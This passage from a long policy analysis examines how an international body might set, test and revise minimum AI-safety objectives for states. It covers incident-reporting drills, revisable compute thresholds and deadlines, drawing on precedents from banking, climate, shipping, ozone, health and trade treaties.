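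| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international mechanisms (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research and risk modelling (11) | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

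Institutions have four indicators, so the researchers made 96 assessments (four for each of 24 countries). About half of those assessments reached the top two tiers, which does not mean that half of the countries are ready. The pattern within the table is more informative than the totals. Countries have done best at office work that a ministry can do, such as adopting standards and joining international groups, and worst at things that need engineers, drills or a confrontation with a company.

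High-income countries scored well above the rest. The three poorest countries scored about the same overall as the upper-middle-income group, but lower in technical safety and accountability.

Two of the lowest scores are for objectives on the list, and both need careful interpretation. To reach tier A for incident reporting, a country needs an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report and an official record, published since 2024, of a particular incident that the authorities received or handled. Only six countries had all three. A country with a working system could miss the top tiers because it keeps incident details confidential. New York's office, for example, will publish only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2028. Tier B requires only a reporting channel, so it is very easy to reach.

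For deployment controls, both routes to tier A require that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Five countries qualified. Others may have the same legal power but have had no occasion to use it, so the number with the power is probably higher than five. The criterion ensures that the power works, but it also gives a government that wants a better grade a reason to suspend an AI system.

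The researchers relied on public documents, and they warn that an arrangement may exist even if they found no evidence of it. A secretive government with a good emergency team would score badly. They also chose the countries partly because information about them was available, so the sample probably looks better prepared than the other 170 or so UN members. Local laws count towards a country's tier, so California's law can improve the grade of the United States. EU law also counts for France, Germany and Italy.

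No indicator mentions data centres or the security of model weights, so the assessment gives no direct information about two of the seven objectives. Its experts and contributors also include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which all have an interest in how governments regulate AI. The main limitation is that the assessment measures the arrangements a country has in place rather than their results, so a country could reach tier S on every indicator and still have more accidents than its neighbours.

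### Turning "have incident reporting" into a test

An objective that requires states to "have incident reporting" is almost impossible to fail. The earlier example is better because it gives states a deadline of the end of 2028 and three days to pass on a report, but it still lacks a definition of "serious", a deadline for companies and a way to prove that the system works.

An international definition of a critical incident could cover any death or serious injury that an AI system causes. It could also cover any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over a frontier system, even when nobody is hurt. The body should not simply copy the definition in New York's law, which counts the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury, by which time a warning is late.

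The deadline for companies matters as much as the one for national governments. If a developer in California takes the full 15 days to report an incident and the national government then takes three, other countries hear of it 18 days after its discovery. Under New York's 72-hour limit, they would hear within about six days. If the international body set a 72-hour minimum standard, California would have to shorten its limit. Both states' limits would meet a 15-day standard, but that standard would be nearly useless against a fast-spreading cyberattack.

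With a 72-hour limit for companies, the objective could have five levels. These are an illustration, and no body has adopted them:

| Level | What the state has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No office that takes reports of AI incidents | None |
| 1 | A named office with a public channel | The legal act that names it, and a reply to a test message within a day |
| 2 | A legal duty on companies to report within 72 hours | The law in force, the reporting form and a penalty for silence |
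| 3 | Reports that reach other states within three days | Twelve unannounced drills during 2028, and a log of real incidents |
| 4 | A system that also learns from near misses | Reports of near misses, a yearly public summary and a list of changes made |

A state would have to meet all the requirements of the lower levels before it could claim a higher one, and the pass mark would be level 3. In each drill, someone acting for the body would send the office an invented report and record when it reached the contact points in other states. The report would count only if it arrived with the essential information. According to IRMI, New York's form covers the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

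Running more drills makes a pass stronger evidence that an office is reliable. Suppose the body ran four drills and required three successes. A good office, which forwards 90% of reports on time, would pass 95% of the time, but a poor office that forwards only half of them on time would still pass 31% of the time. With twelve drills and a pass mark of ten, the good office would pass 89% of the time and the poor one 2%. Because the longer test fails a good office slightly more often, a state that narrowly missed should get a second try. Drills take little effort, since they mostly involve sending a message and timing the response.

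Drills test whether an office forwards the reports it receives, but not whether companies report incidents to it. To test that, the body could take serious incidents it knows of from public databases or other states and check whether the national office had a report of each. A state with no known incidents would pass or fail on the drills alone.

New York would meet most of level 2, with its 72-hour rule and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It would not reach level 3, because its office can choose whether to share reports with other government agencies and has no duty to warn another country. For the United States to pass, the federal government would have to require reports itself or collect them from the states, and then send them abroad. A small island state might pass more easily, since it could enact a short law and keep one person on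 call.

### Measuring laws or measuring results

There is a decent case for having the body count laws. A law is public, two inspectors who read it will usually agree on what it contains, and a government can control whether it passes one. Counting laws is also cheap enough to do for 193 countries every year.

But a law can exist long before anyone enforces it. EU duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 with a grace period of at least a year, during which the ministry generally puts off investigations and fines unless there has been serious social harm. A count of laws would have given both the EU and South Korea full credit from the first day. It would give Britain no credit for the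 work of its AI Security Institute, which has studied many frontier systems.

Results such as fewer accidents, fewer stolen models and faster recoveries are poor tests of whether a state has met an objective, even though they are what people care about. Serious incidents are rare, so most states would record none in a typical year, and the difference between a good year and a bad one would be luck. A state that opens a reporting office will probably see its incident count rise because it has started to find out about them. And when a model trained by one country's company causes harm in another country, it is unclear which state's results should include that harm.

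For most of the objectives, a test of capability avoids the worst of both problems. A fire brigade's inspectors time a practice run rather than wait for a fire or only read the rulebook. The incident drills work in the same way, and so would hiring testers to break into a developer's offices or rehearsing an order to take a model offline. Trager and colleagues proposed something similar. They would certify both a state's laws and its ability to enforce them, probably with a set of defined outcomes like those that finance inspectors use.

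Capability tests have drawbacks. Officials can prepare for the drill and neglect everything else, and a government may refuse to let outsiders rehearse an attack on its most valuable company. Unlike counting laws, the tests also require skilled people. A body with a small budget could start by counting laws in every state and use drills only for incident reporting and emergency powers, where a slow response does the most damage. Security for model weights and data centres would need the most expensive tests, but only in the few states that have weights or data centres to protect.

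## How objectives are adopted, given legal force and revised

Suppose a common minimum is in force, and one of its objectives requires states to register every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2029 the body's scientists report that developers can now produce equally dangerous models with a third of that computation. They ask for a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁵ by January 2030. Whether states can meet that date depends largely on the legal form they chose for the objectives years earlier.

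A computation threshold becomes too high if it isn't revised as algorithms improve. If we assume that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, a threshold that was right when states agreed on it will be twice as high as it should be after eight months and four times as high after 16. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty whose parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. But a change agreed there might not take effect immediately, because changes to many treaties have no effect until enough governments have accepted them.

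### Standards without legal force

The rules on how much capital banks must hold against losses come largely from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Under its charter, the Committee's decisions "do not have legal force" (Basel Committee, 2018). Members decide by consensus, so any member can block a standard. Before they decide, the Committee publishes a draft and normally allows 90 days for comments, or 45 if the change is technical. Members then commit to writing the standard into their own law by a set date, as a minimum requirement that they may exceed.

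A member that reconsiders can delay its national rules without breaking any law, but the delay will be public because the Committee publishes each member's progress. The last parts of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, were due to take effect on 1 January 2023. At the end of September 2026, according to the Basel Committee, three quarters of the members had published all the necessary rules, and 47% had finished putting them into practice. About 85% were applying the new rules on credit risk, but just over 40% were applying those on market risk. Forvis Mazars' *Basel III* (2026) reports that American regulators issued another set of proposals in March 2026.

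More than half of the members are nearly four years late with rules that they all agreed to. However, all but a few have announced that their banks must comply by April 2027. Countries with no seat on the Committee also widely adopt its standards, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. This is a respectable result, given that the rules cost banks money and the Committee cannot punish a government that ignores them.

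A body of this kind would need 45 days for comments. If it met three times a year, as the Basel Committee generally does, it could probably agree on a lower AI threshold within about six months. Countries would then have to write the new threshold into national law. A government that has to pass an act of parliament for every change may well not finish by January 2030. Its law could instead refer to whatever threshold the body currently publishes, so that the national rule changes automatically, though some constitutions may not let a parliament delegate that much power.

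### Framework conventions and their protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims, creates institutions and leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Governments negotiate the convention, sign it and then ratify it, often after a vote in parliament. It enters into force once enough of them have ratified it. From then on, the parties meet regularly and can adopt protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty, so a state can belong to the convention and stay out of any protocol it dislikes.

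The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which entered into force in 2005 and has more than 180 parties, is unusual because its own text sets firm minimum objectives. Within three years of joining, a state must make health warnings cover at least 30% of the main faces of a cigarette pack. Within five years, it must ban tobacco advertising as far as its constitution allows. The parties have added non-binding guidelines, which have sometimes mattered more than the treaty text. In 2008, the guidelines suggested plain packaging, which no country then required. Australia introduced it in 2012, and more than 20 countries have followed. The convention's only protocol, on smuggling, took six years to enter into force, and fewer than half of the parties have joined it.

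For AI, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a convention on sharing benefits, managing global risks and making legitimate decisions, with nine possible protocols. Their safety protocol would sort AI into four tiers:

- Low-risk AI would need no international rules.
- Higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop very high-risk AI.
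- Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed.

A small group of states could adopt this protocol first, although Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it should eventually apply to everyone.

This form lets governments join before they agree on the details, but they may never agree on them. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, therefore recommend listing the protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating each one. Ratification is also slow. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs only five ratifications to take effect, but two years later it had one, from the European Union, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

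If the AI threshold were written into a protocol, lowering it would normally require another round of ratification, which has proved difficult in climate diplomacy.

### Kyoto and Paris

The 1992 climate convention has led to two opposite ways of setting national targets. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments negotiated a target for each industrialised country, which became binding if that country ratified. Developing countries, including China, had no targets. The protocol entered into force only in 2005. The United States never ratified it, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, gave notice in 2011 that it would withdraw. The countries that stayed in met their first targets, although some bought credits from abroad and the collapse of Soviet industry had made the combined target much easier to reach.

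In December 2012, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol agreed in Doha on new targets for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of them and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. If an AI threshold took as long to change, and algorithms improved at the assumed rate, the threshold would be about 4,000 times too high by the time it took effect.

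The Paris Agreement of 2015 legally requires each party to file a national plan every five years with a target of its own choosing, but not to achieve that target. Each new plan is supposed to go further than the last. Between rounds the parties review their collective progress, and they completed the first review in 2023. Nearly every country joined on these terms, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. A party can leave with a year's notice, and the United States has done so twice, most recently in January 2026.

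States have been slow to meet even the duty to file plans. Of the 195 parties, 13 filed their latest plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025, and about 120 had filed by the end of the climate summit in Belém that November.

Under a Paris-style agreement on AI, each state would choose its own minimum, so there would be no common one. A state worried by the scientists' report could lower its threshold the next day, as Paris lets parties strengthen their plans at any time, but a state that preferred 10²⁷ could keep it. Such an agreement would still reduce additive risks somewhat, but it would do little about weakest-link ones.

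The body could combine the two designs by prescribing a short common minimum and asking each state to file its own plan for everything above it. States that want to go further would have a regular opportunity to say so, and the rest would still have to meet the minimum.

### When silence counts as acceptance

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had the Doha problem half a century earlier. Between 1966 and 1973, states adopted six sets of amendments to its 1960 convention on safety at sea. Each amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and according to IMO's *Conventions*, none received it. The agency's newer treaties therefore use tacit acceptance, under which an amendment to their technical rules takes effect unless enough states object by a certain date.

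Under the agency's convention on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, the procedure for the rules on air pollution has four steps, which the IMO describes in its guide to its climate measures:

1. A committee of member states approves a draft, and the agency circulates it to governments.
2. The parties vote. Adoption takes two thirds of those present and voting, and abstentions do not count.
3. Governments then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
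4. If it survives, it enters into force six months later and binds every party except those that formally objected.

The minimum is therefore 16 months from the vote. An amendment on tanker inspections was accepted this way in 2014, and the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To Annex I (Condition Assessment Scheme)* records that no party had objected by the deadline. By contrast, changes to the treaty that founded the IMO still need explicit acceptance. States adopted one set in November 1993, and it entered into force in November 2002, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*.

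Tacit acceptance still works for changes that few states object to. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the agency's environment committee created a zone in the North-East Atlantic with strict limits on ships' exhaust around the end of April 2026, and that the rule enters into force on 1 September 2027.

It has done much less for a change that powerful states oppose. The Net-Zero Framework would make ships pay if their fuel causes too much greenhouse gas. It won the support of 63 states in April 2025 and was due for adoption that October. Before the October meeting, the United States threatened to respond with tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). States then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. In December 2026 the supporters failed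 again. The committee instead approved the outline of a weaker package, and the measures will now start in 2029 at the earliest rather than in 2027, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), which also reports Tonga's fear that the next meeting will be just as deadlocked.

Tacit acceptance avoids waiting for slow governments, but it cannot replace a majority, because silence counts as acceptance only after two thirds of the voters have voted yes.

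Two details of that dispute bear on AI. First, some states wanted the framework to require explicit acceptance, which might have made it enter into force much later. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains that the draft contained fixed dates starting right after the 16 months, so with such a delay some requirements could have applied retroactively. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by counting its deadlines from entry into force. Second, the Atlantic zone and two other uncontroversial amendments were in the same package as the framework, so they had to wait until the following spring. States should vote on a change of threshold separately from anything more contentious.

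The MARPOL timetable would be too slow for the 2029 case. If governments also need six months to study the draft, as they had in 2025, the whole procedure takes 22 months. But tacit acceptance does not require such long periods. An AI treaty might allow 60 days to study a proposal and 90 days to object, and bring the change into force 30 days later, so that the new threshold would apply after about six months.

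The rule for blocking changes would need more thought. Shipping law gives extra weight to countries with large fleets, and the obvious equivalent for AI is computing capacity. If states with half of the world's AI computing power could block a change, the United States alone might hold a veto. Negotiators may have to accept this for the United States to sign. Aviation law has a less drastic option, which lets a state that cannot follow an international standard keep its own rule if it gives notice of the differences.

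The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a stricter procedure. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote, if that majority includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. Such an adjustment binds every party six months after notification, and no state can opt out. Adding a new chemical still requires ratification. Including the six months' notice before the meeting, an adjustment takes about a year, so it would just meet the January 2030 date if the meeting fell at a convenient time. The distinction between adjusting a number and adding a duty is useful for AI.

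### An order from the Security Council

If the UN Security Council finds a threat to international peace, it can act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter to bind every UN member, even without the consent of the states concerned. Any of its 15 members can propose a resolution, which passes if at least nine vote for it and none of Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States vetoes it.

The UN Security Council mostly uses this power against particular countries or groups, but in April 2004 it used it to make a general rule. It feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and two months earlier the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had publicly confessed to his part in spreading nuclear technology. *Resolution 1540* (2004) obliges all states to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that forbid anyone outside government to make or acquire such weapons.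 The Acronym Institute explains that states must also keep control of related materials. Chatham House notes that the Council could impose these duties because it had called the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, as it had already done in 1992.

Resolution 1540 looks much like a minimum objective, but it does not define "appropriate" or "effective" for the laws it requires, and it sets no deadline for them. Writing those laws in 193 states took far longer than adopting the resolution. The UN Security Council first gave a committee no more than two years to examine how states were carrying out the resolution. The Council then renewed the committee for another two years, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, and the present mandate runs until 2032.

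The Security Council could change an AI threshold in a few days if its members agreed. It could also let a committee set the threshold, as it does with the lists of people and companies under UN sanctions. Agreement would be difficult because any of the five permanent members can block the first resolution and every later change. In 2026 President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI at a Council meeting (The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*). A Council order is more plausible after a disaster than before one.

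### EU directives

The European Union routinely sets binding minimum objectives with deadlines. A directive binds each member state to a result but leaves the form and methods to national authorities. The European Commission proposes it, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, adopt it. In most fields the Council needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that votes against a directive must still carry it out, and the Commission can take that government to the EU's Court of Justice if it does nothing.

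The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has requirements close to those a common minimum for AI might include. It requires every member state to have incident response teams and to make operators of important services give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a report within 72. States choose which authority receives the reports, and they may set stricter rules. They had almost two years, until 17 October 2024, to write the directive into national law. Six weeks after the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 states for not having fully done so. EU states are rich neighbours that share a court, so a world body should expect longer delays.

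A threshold in the text of a directive would be hard to change within a year, because the EU would have to amend the directive and then wait for 27 countries to change their laws. The EU's AI Act avoids both steps because it is a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and it lets the Commission change the computing threshold by itself. The Parliament and the Council of the EU then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. This is another form of tacit acceptance, in which elected politicians are the ones who must object in time.

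No world body has a parliament, a court or laws that apply directly in every country. An AI treaty could still copy the delegation, in which politicians decide what the threshold is for and a smaller body adjusts it, though the politicians can veto any change.

### Which form could keep pace

The table compares how long each route would take to lower the threshold, assuming that the necessary majority exists.

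| Route | Who decides | How a state can refuse | Time to a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal standard (Basel) | Members, by consensus | Block it, or fail to act | About six months, plus national law-making |
| Protocol that needs ratification (Kyoto) | The parties, then each government | Decline to ratify | Eight years for the Doha amendment |
| National plans (Paris) | Each state for itself | Choose another number | A day for the willing, perhaps never for others |
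| Tacit acceptance (MARPOL) | Two thirds of parties voting | Object within ten months | 22 months, or about six with shorter periods |
| Adjustment (Montreal) | Two thirds, with both groups of countries | Only by leaving the treaty | About a year |
| Security Council | Nine of 15 members, without a veto | No legal way | Days or weeks |
| EU directive | EU governments and Parliament | No legal way | Two years or more |

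No single route in the table is good enough. The fast ones depend either on a small group that can reach consensus or on five governments that rarely agree about AI. Consensus among all states tends to be slow. According to an opinion article in The Indian Express, UN experts began discussing rules for cyberspace in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms.

It is probably better to give different parts of the common minimum different legal forms. Most objectives, such as having an office that takes incident reports, hardly need revising, so a treaty can set them even though it is slow to amend. The computing threshold belongs in an annex that the parties can change by tacit acceptance within about six months, and national laws should refer to the annex rather than copy the number. At the assumed rate of progress, a six-month delay would leave the threshold about 1.7 times too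 high, which is tolerable.

A formula could shorten the delay further. The annex might contain a threshold that halves every eight months unless the parties vote to stop it. States would consent to the formula once, and the threshold would keep falling even if a meeting broke down. If the real rate turned out to be a halving every 12 months, the threshold would be twice as strict as intended after two years, but the parties would notice the error and could correct it.

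None of this helps until the treaty exists, and the Council of Europe's experience suggests that ratification alone could take years. The states that host frontier developers should therefore start with an informal standard and a published table of who applies it. They could later move the same text into a treaty. The risk is that states use the informal standard as a reason never to negotiate the treaty.

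### The objection from consent

Each of these shortcuts gives states that did not want a change less say over it. A parliament that ratifies a treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ has agreed to regulate a few giant companies. If the body lowers the threshold to 3 × 10²⁵, the country may have to regulate firms that nobody mentioned in the debate. Under tacit acceptance, its government is treated as having agreed even if no minister read the letter announcing the change. Small states are the most likely to miss such a letter, because one official may be following a dozen treaties. Several governments, including India and Pakistan, similarly objected to Resolution 1540 on the grounds that 15 states were legislating for the whole world.

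Large states object too. In February 2026 an American transport official, Marco Sylvester, warned that the future of the IMO was at risk if it took decisions without "explicit acceptance", according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). Oil-producing countries also argue that rules without consensus behind them will not be carried out effectively, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). These countries have an interest in selling oil, but their argument deserves to be taken seriously because the IMO relies on its members to enforce its rules, and an AI body would have to do the same.

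The usual reply is that states consented to the procedure when they ratified the treaty. They knew that the annex could change, they can vote on each change and object to it, and they can leave. This reply is convincing for small technical changes but weaker for large ones such as the Net-Zero Framework. The IMO's lawyers advised that MARPOL could include the new fund for ships' payments if the parties chose to add it, but several governments thought the fund went beyond the convention's purpose.

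A second reply, specific to thresholds, is that leaving a number alone does not preserve what states agreed to. If they ratified the treaty to cover the handful of most advanced models, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would cover more and more ordinary models as companies bought more chips, and it would miss dangerous ones that needed less computation. The law would then differ from what the parliament in the example intended, although nobody had voted to change it.

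Both replies work best if the treaty limits what the fast procedure can do. It might let the parties raise or lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten, which would cover the change to 3 × 10²⁵, and require ratification for larger changes. New duties and demands for money would always need ratification. A change could also lapse after two years unless the parties confirmed it, and a small state could ask for more time to object.

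A right to object has its own drawback, because a state that used it would keep the threshold of 10²⁶, and its developers could train models just below that level without registering them. The objection does no harm if the state has no such developers, and other states can then ignore it. But if the state hosts several, the change fails to cover the models it was meant to catch, even though the treaty has worked as intended.

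## How deadlines are set and what happens to them

A deadline can apply to agreeing on rules or to meeting them. Guterres's call set a one-year deadline for agreeing on a text, whereas the NIS2 directive gave EU governments a deadline for meeting existing requirements. One unwilling government can block an agreement that requires its consent. Governments can miss a deadline for meeting rules even when all of them want to meet it.

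### Deadlines for agreeing on rules

In September 2025, scientists, former politicians and campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on a few uses and behaviours of AI that no country would permit, and to have strong enforcement in place by then. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers gave examples, such as a ban on letting AI systems decide to launch nuclear weapons, but did not endorse a specific list. Governments therefore had 15 months to choose the red lines, define them and set up enforcement.

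With less than four weeks left, no such agreement exists. The closest governments have come is the statement that Finland and Norway launched in September 2026. Twenty-two leaders support it, but Hindustan Times reports that it is not binding and specifies no technical thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it.

Diplomats have missed more deadlines on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without human intervention. In a July 2023 policy paper, quoted by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding treaty on these weapons by 2026. He repeated the date that October in a joint appeal with the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (UN News, 2023).

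The talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its parties gave themselves an easier task in November 2023, when they told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They did not decide what legal form the instrument would take. The experts were to finish by the end of 2025 if they could, and to report to a review conference at the end of 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

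That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a treaty or a decision to negotiate one. The experts now have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). If they recommend a treaty in 2028, states will still have to adopt and ratify it. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations, but he had asked states to finish them by then, so the conference would have missed his target even if it had opened negotiations.

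In October, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had called for negotiations. But the parties to the weapons convention decide by consensus, and Mother Jones names the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents of binding rules. A state that opposes a treaty gets its way if the deadline passes with no agreement, so the deadline puts pressure only on states that were already willing to accept one.

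Those states can set their own deadline if they leave the consensus forum. In May 1996, parties to the same convention agreed on only weak limits on landmines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by December 1997 to sign a complete ban, and 122 states signed on time. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left the treaty. Willing states could probably meet a one-year deadline for AI if it covered only readiness measures, such as incident reporting. They would achieve much less on frontier models without the United States and China.

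### One date for every state

The International Health Regulations require 196 states to be able to detect, assess, report and respond to disease outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) calls these abilities core capacities, and they include laboratories, trained staff and health checks at ports. The regulations took effect in June 2007 and gave rich and poor states the same five years to comply. A state could get two more years if it justified the need and submitted a plan, and could then ask for another two in exceptional circumstances. *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* describes this as a necessary compromise, because many developing countries would find the work difficult.

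The figures in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) cover the 193 states that shared the 2012 deadline:

| What the state told WHO | June 2012 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| It had the core capacities | 42 | 64 |
| It needed an extension | 118 | 81 |
| Neither | 33 | 48 |

By their own account, 22% of the states had met the deadline, and nearly two and a half years later the share was only 33%. *Toward a Common Secure Future* points out that self-assessments are unreliable without independent validation, so the true figures may be lower. WHO has since added voluntary visits by outside evaluators.

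Extensions were easy to get. In 2014 a WHO review committee recommended granting all 81 requests for a second extension, whether or not the state had submitted an adequate plan. Some governments cited wars or natural disasters, while others said only that they needed more time. The committee listed the extensions among the obstacles, because states had focused on moving the deadline rather than building the capacities.

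The committee met during the largest Ebola epidemic on record, in West Africa. WHO's *IHR and Ebola* (2015) concluded that the epidemic had exposed gaps in core capacities and weaknesses in the methods for measuring them. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* attributes the missed deadline to several causes, including competing health priorities, limited international support and weak oversight. Many health ministries also lacked authority over other government agencies whose help they needed, such as those responsible for animal health and ports.

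A yes-or-no count hides some progress. A country that built a good laboratory network but had no plan for chemical accidents counted as a failure, and the review committee found improvements in how states reported outbreaks and worked together. States can also lose a capacity after they have built it. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average self-reported score rose from 68% in 2021 to 72% in 2022, then fell to 66% in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (Xiao, Khut and colleagues, 2025). Nine states' scores changed by at least ten percentage points. An AI incident office could decline just as quickly if two of its three specialists left for the private sector, so one deadline is not enough for this kind of objective, and the body would have to test the office again every year or two.

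### A later date for poorer states, with money

Differentiation means giving states different duties, dates or help according to their means or role. The best-known case of differentiation by date is the Montreal Protocol. The most important chemicals it covers are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam.

Developed countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. As the science grew more alarming and substitutes became available, they agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000, then brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, counted from the 2000 date. They had to freeze their consumption in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010, apart from small essential uses. A developing country could use this schedule only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of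 the main chemicals per person each year.

China and India stayed out at first. They joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to create a fund that pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. The fund might pay for new factory equipment, for example, or for running the government office that licenses imports. Developed countries have paid more than four billion dollars into it. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that spends the money, so neither group controls it alone.

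The treaty also limited trade with states that had not joined. Parties stopped buying CFCs from them in 1990 and stopped selling CFCs to them in 1993. A small country that stayed out and had no CFC factory of its own would therefore have had trouble maintaining its refrigerators. Every UN member eventually joined.

Nearly all developing countries met the 2010 deadline, and China closed its main CFC factories in 2007, more than two years early. Parties have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

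As a developed country, Russia had to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and could not draw on the fund, although its economy had collapsed. It missed the deadline and stopped at the end of 2000, after foreign donors paid to close the factories. In eastern China, illegal production of one CFC caused emissions to rise again from about 2013 until the authorities cracked down several years later.

The parties set more varied deadlines in 2016, when they added hydrofluorocarbons, a group of strong greenhouse gases. Developed countries began cutting their use in 2019, and most developing countries froze theirs in 2024. A third group, which includes India and the Gulf states, has until 2028 to do so. Some of its members are very rich, but the group received extra time partly because air conditioning is hard to replace in extreme heat.

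Governments had an easier task with CFCs than they would have with AI. A few companies made most of the chemicals and soon had substitutes to sell, whereas no company sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model. Officials could also count the goods at ports, which AI models do not need to pass through. The Montreal Protocol's results therefore do not prove that its deadlines would work elsewhere.

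### Dates that each state chooses

The World Trade Organization (WTO) took a different approach in its Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in February 2017 and is meant to get goods through customs faster. Developed members had to apply all of it at once. Each developing member sorted the 36 measures into categories:

- Category A holds the measures that it could apply when the agreement took effect, or a year later if it was one of the least developed countries.
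- Category B holds measures for which it needed more time but no outside help.
- Category C holds measures that it could apply only with more time and outside help.

Members chose their own dates for categories B and C. For category C they also had to describe the help they needed and report what they had arranged with donors. If a member still lacks the capacity after going through the agreement's procedures, it does not have to apply the measure until it acquires that capacity.

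By June 2026 the overall rate of implementation commitments under the Trade Facilitation Agreement was 89%, according to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026). In the agreement's early years it was 60.4%, and only 21.6% for the least developed countries, as tralac's *WTO members take stock of progress on implementing Trade Facilitation Agreement* reported. But the rate counts the commitments that members say have fallen due, so a country that schedules a measure for 2030 is not late in 2026, even if it has done nothing. The rate comes only from members' own notifications, as WTO's *Progress on implementation commitments by Member* explains, and nobody verifies the results.

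Governments sometimes overestimated the time they needed, but more often they underestimated it. The WTO's *Update on ratifications and notifications* (2026) counts extension requests for 364 measures from 50 members, of which 207 were first requests, 82 were second and 75 were third. The third requests came from only ten members, so a few countries seem to be stuck while most others needed one delay or none. Meanwhile, 23 members applied 156 measures an average of 20 months ahead of their own schedules.

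Members most often asked for more time for the "single window" (38 requests), which lets a trader submit all the documents for a shipment in one place. Cooperation between border agencies came next, with 24. Both depend on several agencies working together, and a single window also needs a shared computer system.

Donor help was less certain than the design implies. The WTO knows of donor arrangements for only 26% of the 1,144 measures in category C. Another 13% have no donor, members have applied 3% with their own resources, and the status of the remaining 58% is unknown. Even inexpensive measures are not always maintained. Members have to publish their customs procedures online and send the WTO the links, but 41% of the 4,423 links appear to be broken.

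Letting states choose their own dates for AI objectives would make each government think about who will do the work, because it would have to pick a date and describe the help it needs. The body would also learn which objectives are hard, as the WTO did with the single window. However, a state that dislikes an objective could choose a distant date and remain in full compliance for years.

### Grace periods that kept growing

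An earlier WTO agreement, on intellectual property, sets minimum standards for patents, copyright and trademarks. It took effect in 1995. Developed members had one year to comply, most developing members had five, and the least developed countries had until 1 January 2006.

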